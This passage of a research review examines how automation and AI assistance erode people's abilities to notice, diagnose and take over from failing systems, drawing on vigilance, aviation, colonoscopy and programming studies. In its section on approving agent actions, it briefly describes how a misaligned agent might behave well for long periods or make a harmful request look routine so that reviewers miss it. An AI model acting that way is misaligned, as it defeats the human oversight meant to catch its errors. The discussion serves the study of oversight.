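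This would explain how automation can erode mental skills even in people who fly every week, but the evidence is thin. With 16 pilots, the true correlation between mind-wandering and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues also measured mind-wandering and performance on the same day, so the correlation may reflect a temporary lapse in attention from tiredness or boredom rather than a loss of skill.

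Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied such short-term effects directly by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to help with decisions, and then making the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of control people kept while using the system strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

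Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including complacency and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Passive processing would fit the view that diagnosis is lost first, because a passive observer can read every figure on a screen without working out what the figures mean. Slow decisions alone do not prove that understanding fell while perception held up, since a person who missed a figure would also be slow to decide.

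Handing decisions to a machine does not always reduce people's understanding. In the experiment with coloured boxes in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people had better situation awareness when the computer chose among the options. A person with nothing to decide may stop thinking about the task, or may use the time to understand it better. Both are effects on how well someone understands the current situation, so they are weak evidence of how well that person could diagnose a fault after years of automation.

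### Programmers who meet fewer errors

In programming, an AI assistant can take over diagnosing as well as writing the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how this affects people learning something new. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once and that none of them had used before. Half could ask a chatbot for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

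The developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.74). The developers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the chatbot.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find an error in code and explain it, and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI had more practice with errors. Half of them met at least three errors while working, whereas half of those with AI met at most one. People also learn more from some errors than from others. A mistyped name takes seconds to correct, but fixing a program that doesn't wait for a task when it should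 requires understanding how Trio works. The developers with AI met far fewer errors of this second kind.

Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. Four developers who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code averaged 24 percent and took longest to finish. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. But these groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approaches, so the stronger ones may simply have preferred to work things out themselves.

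This is some of the most direct evidence that AI help can leave people worse at diagnosing, but the participants were new to Trio, so the experiment did not test whether people lose a skill they already have. The comparison between question types was also exploratory, because Shen and Tamkin had not preregistered it.

No quiz question required people to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want syntax errors to affect the scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI use harms diagnosing or executing more. The debugging questions required people both to find an error and to explain it, so a low score could come from poor noticing as well as poor diagnosing.

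The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that such a quiz may not predict how skills develop in the long term. Shen and Tamkin expect the harm to be greater with AI agents than with the chatbot in their experiment, because users of agents can finish a task with even less thought.

### Giving up sooner

People may also diagnose badly because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, alone or with an AI assistant that could give them the answers. After about ten minutes, the experimenters took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty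 for a wrong answer.

| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, where weak participants could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before anyone had AI help. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant (*P* = 0.239).

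In that experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They skipped 13 percent of the last problems, while those who had asked mainly for hints or clarification skipped 5 percent. The two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so something else about them may explain the difference.

People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so this is a short-term effect rather than skill decay. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The people without AI had also just practised more problems alone, which may explain some of the difference in correct answers.

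The experiments did not involve finding faults. Solving a fraction after the assistant has gone means taking over its work, so the results concern executing at least as much as diagnosing. They could still matter more for diagnosing, because a person looking for a fault often can't tell how much longer the search will take and can easily stop at the first plausible explanation. The pilots who never looked at a second altimeter stopped searching too early, whatever the reason. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people who have just lost an AI assistant would also stop looking for a fault too early.

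## The view that noticing is lost first

A person who never notices a failure has no reason to diagnose it or take over. Researchers who think noticing is lost first argue that attention can slip within half an hour, while the skills for diagnosing and executing take weeks or months to fade.

### Half an hour on watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He devised the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and reported its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in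 the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and they have found it in a wide range of tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes. But some experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources at once found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

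*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that Mackworth could also reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Since the decline could be reversed in these ways, the watchers had clearly not forgotten what a double step looked like.

### Why watchers miss more signals

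Since the 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to study what changes during a watch. The theory assumes that each observation gives the watcher some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies by chance, so a normal moment can look suspicious and a failure can look normal. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence from a failure and the average from normal operation, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting a failure.

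People catch fewer failures if their sensitivity falls, because failures then look more like normal operation. They also catch fewer if their criterion rises, because they dismiss evidence they would previously have acted on, but they then raise fewer false alarms.

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion had risen, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity had fallen. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that a higher criterion often explains the decline in detection, and that sensitivity falls only in extremely demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. *The vigilance decrement* discusses another possibility, that people stop watching for a while because they are daydreaming or asleep. In the data, this would be hard to distinguish from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

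### Why rare failures are the hardest to catch

In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2 to 36 percent. When larger discs were more common, people caught a greater share of them and raised more false alarms.

Signal detection theory predicts this even for a perfectly sensible watcher. Let *p* be the share of checks in which there is a failure. To make as few mistakes as possible, the watcher should report one only when the evidence is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a failure as from normal operation. When failures are rare, that is a high bar. The table gives the expected results of 1,000 checks by a watcher with a sensitivity of 2:

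| Failures | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 84% |
| 100 | 46 | 54 | 16 | 46% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | fewer than 1 | 10% |

The watcher sees equally well in all three cases. When failures are rare, the watcher misses fewer in total but is much more likely to miss each one, which matters if a single failure can bring down an aircraft. A watcher who is more worried about misses can lower the criterion, but catching eight of the ten failures in the last row would mean about 122 false alarms. Real people do not calculate any of this and may adjust their criterion by more or less than the theoretical optimum.

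Expectations can also outlast the conditions that produced them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who practised with frequent signals later did better on a test than people who practised with rare ones, whether the test signals were frequent or rare. Someone who learned a job alongside a very reliable machine may therefore get into the habit of not expecting trouble, and be slow to change it even after the machine gets worse.

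### Trusting a steady machine

Mackworth's watchers had to find the signals themselves. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people notice signals that a machine has missed. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight task. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

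After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to complacency, meaning that people check a machine less than they should, given that it can fail.

When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They were evidently able to see the failures, but missed them when they had other work to do and the machine's steady behaviour gave them no reason to check it. By contrast, the 747 pilots who remarked on almost every instrument fault were using the faulty instruments to fly, so their work kept drawing their attention to the faults.

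Experience gives little protection against complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

These experiments show that noticing can lapse, but it may also be a skill that decays. The main evidence for decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the observational study that Gan and Gan discuss.

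Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. It then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

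The share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who constantly rely on such support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. In another experiment, mammogram readers detected less when they expected computer support. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". All of this describes less careful searching rather than a lost ability to recognize adenomas.

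### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The study did not follow the same patients or assign them to the two periods at random. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men (45 percent, compared with 38 percent). Adenomas are more common in men and in older people, so these differences would have opposite effects on how many patients had adenomas, and the analysis adjusted for both. Other differences are harder to rule out. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. For more than a third of the patients in the main comparison, the reason for the examination was unknown. *Augmentation or erosion?*,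 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season or a longer-term trend could also explain a before-and-after difference like this one.

The results with AI switched on give another reason to suspect that the patients differed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Either the doctors had got worse by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because using it had already weakened the unaided performance of the doctors in those trials.

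Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Withdrawal time can strongly affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so if the doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas even without losing any skill.

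Zhou also notes that 19 doctors is a small group, and that there were too few colonoscopies to analyse each doctor separately. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, a drop that could easily be chance. It also fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

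Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) object in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Their objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a proportional drop similar to that in the main result, although it was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are rare and usually larger, so a doctor who had become less thorough might still find them.

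van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more benign explanation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and argues that it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori responded to this and other letters by describing their study as a way to generate hypotheses and calling for careful trials to establish whether the effect is real.

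### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also split the doctors into those who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of colonoscopies before the AI arrived and those who had not. In the rooms without AI, the doctors with higher detection rates maintained them and seemed to improve, while the others did not change significantly.

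*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured what happened after doctors stopped using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

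| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The study also could not have detected a decline in spotting polyps under 5 millimetres. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase and all of them had gained experience by then.

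Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the harm may wear off once the AI is gone. That would fit either a habit of searching less carefully or a skill that comes back with practice.

Okumura and colleagues measured detection without AI while the Japanese hospital was still using AI in its other rooms, much as in Poland, and found no decline, so timing does not explain the Japanese results. The Polish result may still be real, but together the three studies do not establish that using AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps on their own.

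### Approving what an agent does

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve the agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They also cite research finding that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tended to trust an agent to follow its plan, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks of small parts of a program. Both shortcuts save time, but developers who rely on them can miss actions that depart from the plan and errors that the tests don't cover.

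Research of this kind shows how people review an agent's work, but not how many errors they miss. To measure that, researchers need to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with the failures of their automated routine.

The older experiments suggest that people will miss many harmful requests from agents. In the 1993 experiments, complacency appeared only when people had other tasks, and users of agents usually have their own work to do. Harmful requests are also likely to be rare. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see about one harmful request every five days. The pace of requests may matter too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

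But unlike a blip on a radar screen, a request for approval stays there until the user responds. People are more likely to miss brief signals than lasting ones, so an attentive reviewer should have an easier job than Mackworth's watchers. If reviewers still miss harmful requests, they may be approving them without reading them, or they may not understand what the action would do, which would be a failure of knowledge rather than attention.

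A misaligned agent could make problems even harder to notice. It might behave well for long periods, giving its user the same steady experience that made people complacent in the 1993 study, or it might make a harmful request look like the routine ones around it.

### What an alarm can restore

Sceptics can accept most of this evidence and still deny that people have lost the ability to notice. If a telephone call can restore a watcher's performance, the watcher never lost the ability. An alarm might work equally well for a pilot or a programmer. On this argument, comparing half an hour of inattention with months away from flying is misleading, because only the second is long enough for a skill to decay.

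This is a good objection to the claim that noticing decays first, but it is less reassuring about real takeovers. An alarm only helps if it detects the problem, and designers can only build alarms for types of failure they foresee. People who trust the alarm may also watch even less carefully for everything else. Even someone who responds to an alarm at once may need several minutes to work out what is happening, because the alarm cannot immediately give them the picture of the process that Bainbridge's operators came in early to build.

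The Polish study raises the possibility that a reminder isn't always enough. When the system was on, it marked suspected polyps on the screen, so the doctors could tell when they were working without it. If their detection really did get worse, knowing that the system was off did not restore it.

The colonoscopy studies also measured how well doctors find polyps, not how well they notice that the AI has failed. None of the three reported how often doctors using AI found polyps the AI had missed. Regular practice without AI may help doctors stay good at finding polyps, but every detection system misses some, so even an excellent doctor could put each miss down to bad luck. To notice that the AI has started missing more than it should, a doctor also needs to know how many misses are normal and keep track of them over many patients.

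## Whether the three can be lost separately

Automation can erode one ability first only if a person can lose that ability and keep the others. But noticing, diagnosing and executing might all be uses of the same understanding of how the system behaves. If so, they would decline together, and one would seem to decline first only because its test was harder.

### One model, three uses

Psychologists call this understanding a *mental model* or *internal model*. At its simplest, it is a sense of how the system will respond to a given input. An operator who forgets it gets worse at all three abilities. The operator of the steam-heated tank, for example, needs it to judge how far to open the valve (executing), to recognise a wrong temperature (noticing) and to tell a faulty valve from a clumsy correction (diagnosing).

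Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, add that a model includes how much the system normally varies. A gauge reading six degrees away from what the operator expected is clearly wrong if the operator's predictions are usually within two degrees, but it looks normal if they are often six degrees out. They proposed that people who control a system predict it more precisely than people who watch it, because they know exactly what input they gave. If so, practice at executing should also improve noticing.

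### Controlling a cursor or watching it

Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens, who later helped devise the four-stage model, tested these ideas at the University of Illinois. In their experiments, a person used a stick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered around a screen, or watched an autopilot do it. At random moments, the computer changed how the cursor responded. Normally, holding the stick to one side made the cursor move at a fairly steady speed. After the change, the cursor mostly kept accelerating, so a person had to correct much earlier to avoid overshooting. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If they missed it, the cursor went back to normal after six seconds.

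In the 1977 experiment, five student pilots did both jobs. They noticed changes sooner when they were controlling the cursor, but missed more of them. With no other task to do, they caught an average of 48 percent of the changes while controlling and 69 percent while watching. They raised slightly fewer false alarms while controlling. Using a measure that combines catches and false alarms, Wickens and Kessel judged the students only slightly less accurate when controlling.

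Since the same people did both jobs, they could use anything they had learned from controlling when they watched. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore divided 18 male students into three groups for six days:

| Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|
| controlled | watched |
| watched | controlled |
| watched | watched |

Students trained on the first day of each half. On the other two days, each student completed 15 trials of two and a half minutes, with four to six changes in each trial.

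In the first half, the students who controlled the cursor detected changes faster and more accurately than those who watched (*p* < 0.01 for each). Kessel and Wickens combined speed and accuracy into a score on which instant, perfect detection earned 10 points. The gap between controlling and watching was about five times as large as in the 1977 experiment.

Wickens and Kessel thought people who controlled the cursor had an advantage because they could feel the change as well as see it. In the 1977 experiment, the students' hands began to move faster soon after a change, before they pulled the trigger. Many of their detections came in an early burst when they controlled the cursor, but not when they only watched. A later test did not support this explanation. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on detecting failures, reports that Kessel and Wickens expected people to detect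 fewer changes with a stick that offered no resistance, but found that they did just as well.

### Practice that carried over one way

When the students switched jobs, those who had spent three days controlling were better at watching than students who were watching for the first time. More time with the equipment does not seem to explain this, because the students who watched for all six days did not improve in the second half. A later account, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), also reports that people with experience of controlling relied on different cues when they watched.

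Practice at watching helped much less with controlling. Students who had watched first did better on their first test day at the controls than students who had not, but the difference had disappeared by the second day and was not statistically significant overall. Kessel and Wickens concluded that controlling requires its own model, because a person has to learn how their own movements and the cursor affect each other.

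If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, people who stop doing the work by hand may become worse at noticing failures, even if they watch the system every day. Automation would take away manual practice, which helps people both do the work and notice failures, and leave them with monitoring, which helps little with either.

The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how people gain a skill over a few days. To measure loss, researchers would have to train people to control a system, let them only watch it for months, and then test how well they notice failures. The students who never controlled the cursor resemble newcomers to an automated job more than experts whose skills have faded, so the result is better evidence about failing to acquire a skill than about losing one.

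The result is also fragile. With only six students in each group, the benefit of practice at controlling to later watching barely reached statistical significance (*F* = 5.19, where 4.96 was needed). In groups that small, a modest benefit of watching to later controlling could easily go undetected. The five student pilots in 1977 had practised both jobs, yet they watched about as well as the later students who had never controlled the cursor. If controlling reliably improved watching, they should have done better. But the two experiments differed in other ways, such as the amount of training, so this comparison is not conclusive.

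Kessel and Wickens concluded that the models people form by controlling and by watching are "relatively independent". Controlling first helped people when they later watched, but watching first helped only a little with later control. This suggests that the two abilities share some knowledge but not all of it.

### When watching works better

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, got the opposite result. They asked 15 professional pilots to land a simulated airliner in very low visibility. The autopilot handled both sideways and up-and-down guidance, only one of them, or neither. The pilots detected a failure significantly faster in a direction they were only monitoring than in one they were flying by hand. According to Gawron, they missed failures altogether only in a direction they were flying by hand.

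Workload is one possible reason. Flying by hand was the most demanding condition and monitoring the least, so pilots who were monitoring had more attention to spare. Gawron cites William Rouse's suggestion that controlling a system helps people detect failures if doing so gives them useful cues and leaves them enough capacity to use those cues.

But workload can't be the whole explanation. Ephrath and Curry separated its effect from that of flying by hand and found that flying by hand still made a large difference. Wickens and Kessel's students noticed changes faster when they were controlling the cursor, even when they also had a second tracking task. In a 1977 conference paper with the same title, which covered only three people, the advantage of controlling grew as the workload rose, but with five people it stayed about the same.

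The type of failure probably matters more, as Wickens and Kessel suggested at the time. In their experiments, the cursor began to respond differently to the stick, and a person at the controls could discover this through their own corrections. In the landing simulator, the guidance slowly led the aircraft off course, with a sideways error of about 1.25 degrees after 100 seconds (Van den Eijkel, 2023, *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*). Pilots flying by hand were following the faulty guidance, and the aircraft responded normally to their movements, so they had nothing unusual to feel.

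Ephrath's later work with Laurence Young supports this explanation because it found both patterns. According to Van den Eijkel, people who controlled a simple tracking task noticed a change in about one second, while people who watched took three to five times as long. In a landing simulator, however, monitoring was again better. In the tracking experiments, some people moved a stick without knowing that the screen was showing a recording. In one experiment they took about 50 percent longer than people who were in control, and in another they were about as slow as those who watched. Moving a stick seems to help mainly when people can see what their movements do.

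*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of failure. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft, both by hand and on autopilot. In some flights, one engine gradually lost power, which the pilots could see on a gauge. In others, ice built up and slowly raised the nose, with no clear sign on the displays.

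| | On autopilot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Average time to notice the icing | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |
| Noticed the icing only as the aircraft began to stall | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Thirteen pilots first noticed the engine failure from the gauge when flying on autopilot, and 13 first noticed it from the aircraft's movement when flying by hand. The average times were almost the same, so each way of flying seems to have provided a useful cue. Flying by hand seemed to help pilots notice the icing, although the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). On autopilot, the control column moved as the autopilot corrected for the ice, and pilots with their hands on it noticed the problem 23 seconds sooner on average. Pilots can therefore get some of the benefit of flying by hand by keeping their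 hands on the column while the autopilot flies.

These results suggest that noticing is more than one ability. One person may be good at feeling that a system responds oddly, and another at spotting a wrong number on a display. Giving up manual work probably harms mainly the first kind. A programmer reviewing an AI agent's code has nothing comparable to feel, so the cursor experiments are only weak evidence that writing code by hand would help them notice errors. Any benefit would have to come from knowing how the code should behave.

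### What separate loss would look like

One ability can fall while another holds even if both depend on the same understanding. Suppose a person needs a level of understanding of 30 to notice a certain fault and 60 to diagnose it. If their level falls from 80 to 50, they will still notice the fault but will no longer be able to diagnose it. This pattern is therefore not enough to show that the two abilities can be lost separately, because diagnosing may just require more understanding.

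The evidence would be stronger if, on the same tests, some people kept their noticing but lost their diagnosing and others showed the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, and one level of understanding could not explain both results. To show that lack of practice caused it, researchers would need to test people before and after a period without practice, or compare similar people who had practised different things.

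Testing for the reverse takes care, because people can't diagnose a fault they haven't noticed. Experimenters would have to tell participants that something is wrong and then see whether they can explain it. Someone who missed the fault until told about it, but then diagnosed it, would have kept the ability to diagnose.

The studies of pilots don't meet this standard. Mengelkoch and colleagues' pilots forgot procedures but still controlled the aircraft well, and Casner and colleagues' pilots noticed more faults than they diagnosed. Either result could arise because some tests were harder than others. Ebbatson and Haslbeck might have found the reverse pattern among their rusty pilots, but they did not test diagnosis. Combining these studies doesn't solve the problem, because they tested different pilots on different tasks.

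The icing experiment shows that a pilot can exercise one of the three abilities without another at a given moment. Every pilot eventually noticed the problem, but only six named ice as a plausible cause. Others blamed a jammed control surface or shifting cargo, although some said that missing instruments had made the diagnosis harder. The two pilots who flew by hand and noticed nothing until the stall seem to have been correcting for the ice without realising it. But nobody had tested these pilots earlier, so the results can't show that they had lost any of these abilities.

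The closest result to a double dissociation comes from a 1980 experiment by Wickens and Kessel. According to Gawron, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were watching the system, but a second tracking task did not. When people were controlling the system, it was the second tracking task that made detection worse. This suggests that watching and controlling rely on partly different mental resources. However, the experiment compares two ways of noticing failures and doesn't separate noticing from diagnosing or executing. It also tested the effects of distraction rather than lost practice. Its result conflicts with the 1977 experiment, where a second tracking task harmed detection about equally whether people were watching or controlling.

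### Looking without taking it in

Even when researchers know what a person did, it is sometimes hard to tell which ability failed. In an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, some participants looked at readings that contradicted a machine's advice and still followed the advice. They may have failed to notice the contradiction, or noticed it and explained it away.

An experimenter could tell a failure of noticing from a failure of diagnosis by stopping the task and asking what the reading was, whether it fitted the machine's advice, and what might explain any conflict. Someone who looked at the reading but can't remember it wasn't paying attention, which is a failure of noticing. Someone who saw the conflict but wrongly decided that the instrument was broken failed at diagnosis, as the crew of Flight 006 did with their attitude indicators.

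The hardest case is a person who remembers the reading but saw nothing wrong with it. This is still a failure of noticing, because the person never recognised that the system needed intervention. But they may no longer know what a normal reading looks like, in which case watching more carefully would not help much, and they would also lack knowledge they need to diagnose the fault.

Executing and diagnosing overlap too. Some pilots in the icing experiment briefly stopped correcting to see what the aircraft would do. Wickens and Kessel list the ability to run such tests as one advantage of being in control. A person who has lost the feel of the controls may be unable to interpret the result, as Bainbridge warned.

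The evidence supports only a partial separation between noticing, diagnosing and executing. Researchers can measure them separately, and a person can fail at one while managing another. But the three probably depend in part on the same knowledge, and practice at one can sometimes improve another. A pilot who flies accurately by hand may still be poor at diagnosing faults, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of skill at the others. A decline in hand-flying, however, is a reason to check whether the pilot has also become slower to notice when the aircraft responds abnormally.

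## Which capacity fails soonest when they are measured together

Comparing the three capacities fairly would require scoring each one separately in the same people doing the same job. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) came close in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which used a simulated life-support system. They took the automation away from people who had got used to it, and also made it give wrong advice.

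### Two hours with an aid

Fifty-six engineering students supervised the air supply of a simulated space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and three other quantities in range by itself, but faults such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor could upset it. An alarm signalled every fault. The student then opened gauges and graphs to find the cause and chose a repair from a menu. During the repair, which took a minute, the student had to control the affected part of the system by hand. As side tasks, the students logged the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared.

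On the first day, everyone learned to do all this without help. On the second day, Manzey and colleagues split the students at random into four groups of 14 and gave three of the groups an aid. The simplest aid named the fault. A more automated one also listed the steps to take, and the most automated one carried out those steps as soon as the student confirmed them. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three.

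The aids diagnosed the first six faults correctly but misdiagnosed the seventh, which occurred at the end of the fourth block. The students knew that the aids were reliable but not perfect, and that they should check the diagnoses before acting.

| | Aid named the fault | Aid also listed the steps | Aid also carried them out | No aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, first block | 86% | 81% | 86% | 87% |
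| Change in correct diagnoses, first to last block | not significant | not significant | not significant | not tested |
| Control of oxygen, first to last block | better | better | slightly worse | better |
| Got the seventh fault wrong | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Diagnosing held up best. After an aid had named every fault for them for two hours, the students diagnosed faults without it about as accurately as they had at the start, and they found the right repair faster. They apparently kept learning about the system while checking the aid's diagnoses. But each group met only 84 faults per block, so the experiment could have missed a drop in accuracy of several percentage points.

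Manzey and colleagues measured executing by how long the oxygen level stayed out of range during a fault. Between the first block and the last, students who had kept doing the hand control improved, but those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. Slow diagnosis probably doesn't explain this, because the change in that group's diagnosis times did not differ significantly from the change in the others'. To test the difference in executing, Manzey and colleagues pooled the other two aided groups. The result was only just significant (*F* = 4.46, *p* < 0.05), and they call it weak.

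### Opening a reading without taking it in

In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, noticing suffered most. When the aid misdiagnosed the seventh fault, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The aided groups diagnosed faults well on their own in the next block, so most of the 18 probably knew enough to see that the aid was wrong, though the researchers do not report their individual results.

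Of the 18 students who missed the aid's error, seven had not finished checking its diagnosis. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Until then, students who caught the error and students who missed it had checked at the same speed. Those who caught it spent longer on each of the contradictory readings, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed the error had looked at the readings without taking them in.

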